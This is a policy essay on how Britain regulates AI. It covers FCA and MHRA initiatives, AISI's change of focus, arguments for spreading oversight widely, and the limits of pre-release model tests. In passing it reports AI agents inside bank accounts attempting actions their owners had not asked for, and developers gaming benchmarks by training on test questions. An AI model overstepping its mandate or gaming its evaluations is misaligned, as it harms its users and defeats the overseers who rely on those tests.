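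A second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include help with investment choices, payments made by AI agents and detection of money laundering. They get tailored support from the FCA and from Advai, a company that tests AI systems, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).

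In October the FCA published what it had learned from this work and from its ordinary supervision in *AI in financial services* (2026). It has 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. The FCA had promised such examples in March, after a recommendation from MPs on the Treasury Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

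The FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff at these firms had no clear way to raise problems, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Other firms assumed that customers would understand text written by AI. One firm instead tested new replies to complaints on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer than the old ones.

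These findings are useful because they are specific. A firm that handles complaints can copy the test, and a supervisor can ask a firm why it hasn't. The FCA told firms to apply existing rules and made no new ones. By then 86% of financial firms were using AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), so a regulator that waited for an AI Act would have left most of the industry without guidance.

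It is too early to tell whether customers are better off. The FCA (2026) will not publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing until early 2027. The firms also volunteered to let their regulator observe them, so they are probably more careful than firms that did not.

The FCA also has little power over AI companies outside the financial industry. According to The Paypers, 80% of less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they follow a general-purpose chatbot's advice and lose money. The FCA can make a bank test its own chatbot, but it has only called on providers of general-purpose chatbots to add clear disclaimers.

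### L-plates for medical AI

The MHRA instead asked outsiders to redesign its rules. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with experts in medicine, technology and regulation. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over the following year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

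The commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls often want change, so the figure may overstate discontent with the framework.

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most original was staged authorisation, which the commission compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully as evidence grew that it worked well. The hospital's diagnostic assistant might begin on a few wards, with a doctor checking every suggestion.

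The commission also wanted continuous monitoring of AI devices, safety records that the public can look up, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who led its technology group, explained that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and change after a hospital starts using it. A single approval before sale is therefore not enough. Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals, agreed that performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company would gain business from compulsory monitoring, but it also sees these systems at work every day.

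A general AI regulator could have come up with staged authorisation, but it would have needed clinicians to design the stages. That supports leaving medical AI to the MHRA. The commission, however, took a year to report, and so far it has produced only recommendations. The MHRA's announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, quoted the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, promising that it "will act on the recommendations". After receiving them, the government and the MHRA promised to consider them carefully and respond later. Even good recommendations won't help a hospital that can't carry them out. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI safely.

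### Strengths and weaknesses

Two months after the white paper, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) gave the sector approach a mixed review. It praised the approach's flexibility and attention to context. At the time, the EU had to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models, and the paper noted that such changes would be much harder once the Act became law. A British regulator could instead update its guidance. The College of Policing, for example, had told forces in England and Wales how to use live facial recognition under existing law.

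They also thought having many regulators leads to more new ideas. The FCA launched its first regulatory sandbox for financial companies in 2015. The ICO then set up its own for products that use personal data, and regulators around the world adopted the idea. AI Live Testing and the proposed medical L-plates suggest that British regulators are still inventing new methods.

But Roberts and colleagues warned that guidance protects people only as well as the law behind it. They worried that the government was weakening the regulators its plan depended on, for instance by proposing that ministers approve the ICO's codes of practice. They also complained that the CMA's new digital markets unit lacked legal powers, but Parliament granted these in 2024.

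They expected general-purpose AI to cause the most trouble. If regulators interpreted the five principles differently, a company might look for the regulator that was easiest to satisfy. The maker of the diagnostic assistant, for example, might describe it as an administrative tool to avoid the MHRA's requirements for medical devices. A single regulator would also have boundaries to enforce, but a company could not choose a more lenient regulator instead.

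Devolution makes the approach harder to coordinate. Health policy is devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while data protection is not. If a hospital in Glasgow bought the diagnostic assistant, it would still deal with the MHRA and the ICO, but a Scottish body, rather than the CQC, would inspect the hospital. A UK-wide AI law would run into the same problem, because Westminster might need the devolved governments' consent for parts of it.

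Roberts and colleagues recommended keeping the sector approach but giving regulators more powers, capacity and better coordination. They wrote too early to judge its results, but their main prediction about general-purpose AI has held up well. The government conceded much of the point nine months later.

### Existing regulators or something new

The phrase "sector regulators" is slightly misleading, because the ICO and the CMA work across the whole economy. Florian Ostmann, head of AI governance at the Alan Turing Institute, made this point to the Lords committee in October 2023. He therefore saw the choice as between existing regulators and "setting up something new".

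If nobody enforces fair treatment or privacy consistently across sectors, Parliament can strengthen a body that already covers them all. It needs a new body only for work that no existing regulator can reasonably take on. That may include overseeing the safety of a developer's internal tests, but it does not include overseeing the diagnostic assistant's effect on patients.

Ostmann thought existing regulators were often best placed to design new rules, but did not think they could manage alone. Financial regulation, for example, applies to firms inside a legal "perimeter", which often includes the companies that use an AI system but not its developer. The FCA can hold a bank responsible for its chatbot even if the bank cannot find out how the developer trained the model.

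He suggested some fairly modest remedies. Parliament could make it easier for regulators to share the results of their investigations, since they found sharing them very difficult. Developers could register their models in a central database and report on capabilities and incidents in a common format, so that regulators didn't each have to ask for the same information. These changes would centralise information about AI while leaving most decisions with the regulators who know each field.

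### Industry and inconsistent rules

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the government's approach, according to its 2024 response. Their support is unsurprising, because rules about the use of AI put most of the compliance work on their customers.

The views of smaller companies are more informative. Katherine Holden spoke to the Lords committee on behalf of techUK, a trade association with about 1,000 members, around two-thirds of them small or medium-sized. Its members thought that sector regulators understood their own rules and how companies in their field used AI, and so could best judge where the gaps were. But their support was conditional on more money for regulators, a common definition of high-risk AI, and a central coordinating body independent of ministers.

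Companies' main complaint is that different regulators may make inconsistent demands. The white paper illustrates this with an invented company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to use AI to set its prices. The company has to consider data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, and it delays its product because it cannot work out how to comply.

Some of these laws may conflict. The insurer may need to know its customers' ethnicity to check whether its prices discriminate against an ethnic group, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. A large insurer can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a start-up may give up.

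The government's answer was for regulators to coordinate. They could publish joint guidance, and ministers paid for a trial service in which companies could get advice from the ICO, FCA, CMA and Ofcom together. The government also defended some of the inconsistency, because the approach is meant to let regulators treat medical software differently from a shop's chatbot.

A new regulator would not resolve the complaint unless Parliament also took powers away from the existing ones. Four regulators make six pairs whose rules might conflict, and a fifth would raise that to ten. The insurer would still have to obey equality and data protection law, along with the new regulator's rules.

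But coordination depends on the regulators agreeing. If the ICO told the insurer not to collect data on ethnicity and the FCA told it to prove that its prices were fair, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could bring the two regulators together but could not overrule either.

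## The case for spreading problem definition and adoption decisions widely

When the ICO and the FCA argue about how an insurer should check its prices for ethnic bias, they have already agreed that biased prices are the problem. A customer might be more upset that nobody at the company can explain her premium, and a claims handler might be more worried about software that could replace him. Neither belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the two regulators coordinate.

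People who want to share decisions about AI more widely start from this gap. They first ask who decides what the problem is, and they expect even a well-run expert body to define it narrowly. Specialists in pathogens and hacking will mostly look for those risks, because they know how to measure them. A minister who gets precise figures on hacking and nothing on medical secretaries' jobs could easily conclude that hacking matters more, simply because it was measured.

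### Why ask more people

Three separate arguments support this view, and they lead to different reforms.

One argument for spreading these decisions widely is that the people AI affects know things experts don't. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

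Ward staff were well placed to notice that something was wrong, but it took a published study to establish how many cases the tool missed, so somebody still has to turn local knowledge into evidence. If the value of local knowledge were the only argument for spreading decisions widely, AISI could interview more nurses and patients and still make all the decisions itself.

Another argument is that choosing which harms matter is a political judgement, like deciding how much risk to accept. A hospital might have to weigh its secretaries' jobs against saving each doctor an hour a day. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about AI risk, because experts start from different worldviews. The pair want policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept. Regulators sometimes say that they should not make such choices alone. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive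 of the FCA, told MPs in October 2026 that the law might eventually need to cover AI tools that give general financial information, but that this was a question for society and Parliament as well as his agency.

Elections give voters little influence over such judgements about AI, though ministers can fairly reply that voters elect people to make them. A general election settles hundreds of issues at once, and nobody could use their vote in July 2024 to say whether AISI should study bias.

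The third argument is about mistakes. Suppose ten hospitals need a note-taking tool, and whoever chooses one has a 10% chance of picking a dangerous product. Either the government chooses one tool for all ten, or each hospital chooses independently.

| Invented example | One national choice | Ten independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals with a dangerous tool | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital has one | 10% | 65% |
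| Chance that all ten have one | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

If ten hospitals each decide whether to adopt a tool, instead of one body deciding for all of them, the average number of bad choices does not fall. A small chance that all ten choose badly becomes a large chance that at least one does. This is usually better for hospitals, because patients can go elsewhere and the other nine hospitals can learn from the first one's mistake. Spreading the decision is far worse when one bad choice is enough to cause a disaster, as it would be if ten companies each decided whether to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

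The arithmetic also depends on the ten choices being independent, which they would not be if all ten tools ran on the same frontier model.

### The renaming of February 2025

When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, they also redefined the problem it was supposed to work on. Kyle set out the new definition in a written statement on 24 February 2025.

Most of the additions concerned crime and national security. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office and study, among other things, how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community. Kyle kept in the institute's remit the risk that models might cause harm without anyone misusing them.

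He moved two subjects out of the team's focus, writing that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (Thian, 2025) reports that the government's press statement said more bluntly that the institute would not focus on either.

Kyle gave several reasons. He said the new name described what the team had always focused on. He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance. He also argued that if the government protected people from those who would use AI against them, they would trust AI more and the economy would gain more from it.

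The claim about what the team had always done is only partly true. Most of its published testing concerned security, but its 2023 founding document listed biased outputs among the harms it would evaluate. The assurance that others would look after bias no longer looks reliable, because Burnham broke up Kyle's old department 17 months later.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies, was worried about the British institute's link with the Ministry of Defence. AI companies had begun offering their models for military and intelligence work. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers, which include hackers attacking the models or extracting sensitive data from them. But she warned that superficial checks could make these systems appear safe before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators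 insulated from partnerships with industry.

Khlaaf and Kyle were both talking about security, but Kyle's examples of threats were criminals, terrorists and hostile states, while Khlaaf's main example was the government's own use of AI. So even after ministers have picked a broad subject such as security, much of the problem still has to be defined.

Others objected to the narrower scope. Thian reports that commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page wrote that AI safety also includes transparency, bias, data security and responsible use. The technology site The Register joked that Britain would tolerate racist AI provided nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. A few LinkedIn comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but the government published no better evidence with its announcement.

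Kyle had a point about bias, because computer scientists in Whitehall are a strange group to decide what counts as discrimination, which Parliament has already defined in the Equality Act. But choosing to study weapons instead of unfair treatment is also a value judgement. One minister made that choice and announced it at a security conference, and the job applicants and benefit claimants whom biased software might harm had no formal part in it.

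The damage was limited because universities and the ICO could continue studying the subject, and anyone could use AISI's own software to test for bias. This is a good practical argument for having many centres of research, because when one narrows its focus, the others can take over the work it drops if they have the money.

### Eleven people at the AI Fringe

During the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI to ask ordinary people what the problem is. The organisers picked 11 people at random, in a way meant to reflect the diversity of England's population. Over several days they attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London alongside the summit, and discussed what they heard with each other and with experts. They then presented their recommendations to people from government, industry and charities.

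Their list looked quite different from the institute's first four research areas. They wanted training and support for people whose jobs would change, efforts to help everyone understand AI, more openness from companies and government, and a continuing national conversation about the technology. They also asked for a British system of governance centred on citizens and for a global governing body.

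The last request suggests that public participation need not lead away from central institutions. The people who made it wanted a say in what the institutions were for, and they were happy for some of them to be very large.

Eleven people are too few to show what the country thinks, and a different 11 who had gone to other talks might have produced a different list. Random selection does prevent companies and campaign groups from flooding the panel with their supporters, as they can with an open consultation. The panel's greater weakness was that nobody in government had to act on its recommendations or explain why not.

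### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known general case for spreading control of AI widely. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people needed time to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than while companies develop it.

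They describe five levels at which someone could control an AI system, from highest to lowest: governments, model developers, companies that build applications, deployers and end users. A policy of nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, puts control at the highest level possible. They prefer resilience, the ability to keep working and recover when something goes wrong, which usually puts control at the lowest level possible.

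Criminals send phishing emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A developer can hardly stop its model from writing these emails without also blocking ordinary business letters. But email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, restricting access to dangerous materials hinders a bioterrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

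The essay objects to control at the top mainly because it creates a single point of failure. If the plan depends on keeping a model locked up, a thief who copies the model defeats the plan. Relying on a few models has a similar weakness, because a flaw in one becomes a flaw in every product that uses it. In the 2000s, computer worms spread across the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

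They think most resilience policies, including early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. But they acknowledge that having several regulators and openly available models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone builds one. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not careful institutions. A hospital might spend months in meetings about a sepsis tool while, according to a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

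That is a serious problem for anyone who wants nurses and patients to share in adoption decisions, because the doctors may have already decided by the time the committee meets. The AI Futures Project also expects the most important early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hospital committees have no influence over those.

The group's other main argument is that filters and training are enough against ordinary criminals but would not stop a determined intelligence service, which it expects future AI to resemble more closely. It also doesn't accept uncertainty as a reason to wait. In early March 2020, many people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for, and they lost valuable time.

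In a recent Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, 80% of the 105 that answered in full had already deployed AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with adoption taking decades. But they used the agents mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, which fits better with slow adoption. The firms that took part may also be keener on AI than those that didn't.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that AI's effect on jobs had so far been normal but thought its dangers were not. He argued that AI's new abilities can surprise even the companies that build it, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such restrictions would gain a few months at most,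 because open-weight models soon catch up. They said governments should use that time to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves.

They also admitted that resilience requires many organisations to do their part and cooperate, which the American government is bad at organising. This may be the biggest practical weakness of their position. Banning one company's product is much easier. Britain has a more centralised state, but it has had similar difficulty replacing the NHS's computer systems.

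After the summer's hacking incidents, they conceded more in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had neglected risks that arise during development and testing, and had relied too much on companies to take basic precautions. A deployer cannot reduce those risks by choosing products carefully.

### Fishers and police departments

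Narayanan and Kapoor call their system of several regulators "polycentric". The idea, which is much older, describes an arrangement with many decision-making centres that are formally independent of one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying how such arrangements work.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. Their cooperative spent roughly ten years working out a solution. Each September the fishers drew lots for a starting spot, then moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement was easy, because a fisher arriving at a good spot on his day would notice anyone who had taken it. The fishers defined their problem as fights over spots and solved it, whereas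 a distant ministry might well have defined it as too many boats.

Ostrom had earlier studied American police forces, when reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. In her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she reported that her team had found no large, centralised department that did better across several measures than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. This finding applied to direct services, such as patrols. For crime laboratories and radio communications, metropolitan areas with only a few providers were more efficient.

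That division fits the British argument well. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is like running a crime laboratory, since both need rare skills. Deciding whether a particular ward should use a note-taking tool is more like patrolling a neighbourhood. The comparison supports dividing oversight by task, though it doesn't prove anything about AI.

Ostrom's successful groups had advantages that AI users often lack. The fishers could see the sea and each other's boats, but a nurse cannot see when a developer changes the model underlying an AI tool. Ostrom also found that local groups did better when higher authorities recognised their right to make rules and when they had cheap ways to settle disputes, so her work gives little support for keeping central government out of AI oversight.

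Her idea is also broader than the one in *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends several regulators that ideally compete with one another. That would give companies more choice, but their customers and staff would not necessarily have any more say.

### AI agents in bank accounts

Most adoption decisions attract little attention. An exception came in autumn 2026, when large American banks had to decide whether customers could let AI agents use their accounts.

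Some customers had given AI agents their usernames and passwords so the agents could pay bills or track spending. In October, Axios reported that banks were detecting these agents inside accounts, and that some agents had attempted things their owners had apparently not asked for. Reuters confirmed on 22 October that major banks were restricting them, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan Chase also restricted them. Neither Axios nor Reuters had confirmed that any customer had lost money.

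In November, Citibank changed its terms so that customers who let an outside AI agent into their accounts are responsible for whatever it does, even if it makes a mistake or someone hacks it. JPMorgan and Bank of America had already made similar changes, and Citizens and PNC matched Citibank's, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

In some ways this is how supporters of diffuse decisions want the system to work. The banks noticed a new problem in their own systems and acted within weeks, without waiting for a law. Several still let approved services read balances and transactions but not move money, and Google and Anthropic introduced read-only tools. If the restrictions turn out to be too strict, a bank can lift them the next day.

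But the banks also defined the problem, largely as their own liability. For a customer with poor eyesight who relies on an agent to pay her bills, the problem might be that her bank's website is hard to use. Citibank's new terms put no extra liability on customers who use the bank's own AI tools, so they also favour its products over its rivals'. Five banks that adopt much the same terms in quick succession are hardly deciding independently. A customer who dislikes the terms may have trouble finding a large bank without them.

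Britain's regulator, the FCA, got involved earlier in the process. In late November its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer agents for financial services. The FCA's main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation, and some products may need it from launch.

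A British bank that copied Citibank's terms would also have to reconcile them with the Consumer Duty. So British banks can make their own adoption decisions, but a public body limits how far they can push the costs onto other people. The FCA plans to develop a framework for these agents, covering, for example, how an agent proves its identity and who is accountable for it. It named industry, other regulators and frontier AI companies as its partners, and could easily add customers.

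### Harms that nobody sees whole

If a model update makes note-taking tools drop allergies from one record in 5,000, each hospital may see a single odd case and blame a tired doctor. Spreading decisions widely makes such a pattern harder to spot. A column in the Hindustan Times, *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils of creating a world more complex than we need*, describes the same problem with ordinary software. When a large system fails, finding the cause can take hours because the knowledge needed is scattered across many organisations. The column also gives an example of the danger of centralisation. A single operator runs the network that carries a huge share of India's everyday payments, and in spring 2025 the network failed four times in under three weeks.

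Central incident reporting, which Ostmann suggested for developers, would help here too. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses. A hospital that used a shared database to report its one missing allergy would still be free to choose a tool, and would find out much sooner that others had the same problem.

AISI cannot show a citizens' panel secret details, such as exactly how a model helped a novice recover a virus. The panel doesn't need those details to discuss whether the country should spend more on pandemics or on discrimination at work, much as MPs vote on the defence budget without reading war plans. But it would have to rely on AISI's summary to know roughly how large each risk is, so experts would still shape its answer through what they chose to include. Giving a few lay members security clearance would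 help, though they might come to think like the people who briefed them.

### Who gets heard, and who answers for it

Inviting everyone to take part does not make them equally able to do so. A technology company can send a lawyer to every meeting, while a care worker on shifts may lose a day's pay to attend one. If the government does no more than open up the discussion, the best-organised groups will probably define the problem, and they can then say that the public agreed.

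Organisers can reduce this advantage by choosing members at random, as the People's Panel did, and by paying them. Legal rights help more. British employers must already consult safety representatives about how new technology at work affects health and safety, which gives staff a reason to expect an answer. But the duty covers no other effects, and the employer can go ahead over staff objections. A stronger right might let staff insist on a trial period before a hospital adopts an AI tool permanently.

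People gain little from "control at the lowest level" if they cannot inspect the product, negotiate the terms or afford the loss. The American banks, for example, left the final choice about outside agents' use of passwords partly to customers, then made those customers responsible for the consequences.

Shared decisions can also leave nobody accountable. If a committee of doctors, secretaries and patients approves the note-taking tool and it harms someone, the hospital's managers may blame the committee, and the committee may cite AISI's tests of the model. Existing law prevents some of this, since the hospital owes its patients a duty of care whoever sits on the committee. The hospital can prevent more of it by naming one director who signs the contract, publishes the committee's advice and explains any decision to ignore it. The secretaries would then influence the decision without having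 to defend it in court.

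## Whether tests of a model can show that its uses are safe

A hospital committee that cites AISI's tests when it approves a note-taking tool assumes that results for a model also hold for a product built on it. If that is right, a national institute can find most of the danger before release, and everyone else can rely on its results. But if most of the danger comes from how people use a model, the hospital will still have to check for itself whether the tool is safe, however well AISI does its job.

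### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 when AISI was six months old, is the most direct British attack on relying on model tests. It argued that AISI's approach was not providing proper assurance that AI systems were safe.

Some of the criticism concerned the tests themselves. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose tests the model is likely to do well on. Testers also look harder for some risks than for others, and the usual methods are particularly bad at finding harm to minority groups.

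Models also change, and even a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. AISI might therefore test one version of a model while the public gets another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute compared to a "bait-and-switch".

Its most basic objection was that nobody can judge a model's safety in isolation. A regulator assessing a new cancer drug has a good idea who will take it and why, so the regulator can weigh the benefits against the side effects. But a general-purpose model might be used to write a shopping list or to help a doctor choose a treatment. Testers would need to know how it will be used, and how people respond to its answers, before they could call it safe.

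The Ada Lovelace Institute published the evidence two months later in *Under the radar?* (2024). Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They found no standard methods for evaluating models and no agreement on what "evaluation" meant. Some people used the word only for tests of a model's answers, while others included studies of its effects on users and society. People affected by AI had little part in designing the tests, and interviewees said that bad results did not always change a company's plans. The interviews can show what worries specialists, but 16 are too few to establish how common each problem is.

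The institute wanted AISI and sector regulators to test specific products in specific settings together, starting with AI products that the government was itself trying out. It also wanted laws that would make companies hand over models, training data and documents, and would let both AISI and the regulators block unsafe releases. According to *Safety first?*, safety regulation of this kind typically costs more than £100 million a year, which is at least 50% more than AISI's present budget, and industry might have to pay some of it. The proposal would strengthen both AISI and the sector regulators, so it is hard to classify as either centralised or diffuse oversight.

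This position is in some tension with *Under the radar?*, which ranked three ways for governments to use model tests by how workable they were at the time. Gathering evidence for policy came first, investigating a particular company or model came second, and licensing models before release, which is roughly what a power to block releases would involve, came last. The institute answered that regulators in other industries get good evidence because companies need their approval, so the power has to come before the tests can improve. That is plausible, but for the first few years regulators would make high-stakes decisions with tests that the institute itself considered inadequate.

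The complaint about gaming applies less to AISI than to companies' own tests, because AISI keeps its questions secret. The complaint about changing versions has held up well. In 2026, Mythos Preview's scores on AISI's tests rose within weeks, when AISI tested a newer version under the same name.

### One error rate, two uses

To see why the setting matters so much, suppose a hospital uses one model to draft 10,000 appointment letters a year and to sort 10,000 patients by how urgently they need a doctor. If the model makes a serious mistake 1% of the time in both jobs, it makes 100 serious mistakes in each.

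A clerk reads the letters and catches 90 of the mistakes. Each of the other ten costs about £20, because somebody has to phone the patient and rearrange an appointment. Nurses also check how the model has sorted the patients, but they are busy and the model is usually right, so they catch only 50 mistakes. Most of the patients affected by the other 50 come to no harm, but a few become very ill, and the average cost per missed mistake is £10,000.

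| Invented figures for one year | Drafting letters | Sorting patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model's error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes that staff miss | 10 | 50 |
| Average cost of a missed mistake | £20 | £10,000 |
| Expected harm | £200 | £500,000 |

The expected harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the error rate, the share of mistakes that staff miss, and the harm from each missed mistake. A test of the model measures only the error rate, which is the same in both columns, but the expected harm is 2,500 times as great in one column as in the other.

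The hospital can also reduce the harm more than the developer can. If the developer halves the error rate, the cost of sorting patients falls to £250,000. If the hospital instead gives its nurses enough time to catch 90% of mistakes, the cost falls to £100,000. Tests of the model alone would not show that improvement.

The example favours model tests because it assumes that the testers know the right error rate for each job. In practice they have to estimate it from other tasks.

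### What AISI has changed

AISI has moved some way towards its critics' position. In July 2025 it wrote in *Navigating the uncharted* that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them, rather than from the technology itself. It also said there was no reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI. AISI now lists "societal resilience" and "human influence" among its research areas, alongside hacking, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems.

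Some of AISI's research follows from this. It has analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents do, and studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. It has also built a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are, with questions phrased the way real users ask them.

These studies are about use in general. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant needs to know how that product performs with its own staff and patients, and AISI's published list of work includes no joint test of that kind with a sector regulator.

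AISI also coordinates a network of similar institutes from ten members, including the United States, Japan and the EU. In February 2026 AISI reported a consensus in the network that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but the members had not settled on how to do it. (A system is the model together with everything around it, such as its instructions, tools, filters and screen design.) According to AISI (2026), the network had completed its first guidance on best practice by July and was still discussing how to evaluate agents. So AISI now accepts much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument in principle, but doesn't yet have an agreed method for acting on it.

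### How well scores predict use

Most published evidence concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. One of the paper's authors works at AISI.

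A benchmark score is good evidence of how a model will do on new cases that resemble the test questions. To infer how many errors the model will make in use, somebody has to justify further assumptions, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that borrows its questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is little evidence of how well the model handles awkward ones.

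Running more benchmarks may not help much. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the models' scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The typical error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks, so a model with 49 good scores has passed far fewer than 49 independent checks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which looks at tests of common sense, also describes the link between benchmarks and usefulness outside the test as "relatively unmapped".

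*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes systems in education, healthcare and software engineering that did well on benchmarks but often were not reliably useful. One common mistake is to treat short-term performance with AI as a lasting skill. For example, a pupil who writes a better essay with a chatbot may not have learned to write better without it.

Scores from testing a model through an API do not reliably carry over to the chatbot that the public uses, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). AISI also tests models through an API, so its results might not hold for a finished chatbot either.

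This evidence concerns academic benchmarks, and AISI's long agent tasks and trials with people are more realistic than most of those. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion about pre-release tests in general. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that these tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and AISI provided part of its secretariat.

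One study they cite supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about versions particularly well. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores barely changed. A company could make such a change to a chatbot to please its customers, without expecting it to affect safety.

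### People with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment in Britain on the difference between how language models perform alone and how they perform when people use them. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems they might have at home and asked them to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

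Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a model did better than those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People with and without a model did about equally well at choosing the right kind of care.

Information was lost at two points. Many participants told the model only some of the symptoms, so it mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Many then failed to pick the right suggestion from the several it offered. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

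The usual tests would not have revealed this. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions bore little relation to how well people did when using the models. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models posing as patients, a cheap method that is popular with testers. The simulated patients did better than the real people and gave almost no indication of which problems real people would struggle with.

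The experiment is limited because the participants were not ill and the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be much better at prompting users for missing details. That would narrow the gap, but only another trial with real people could show by how much.

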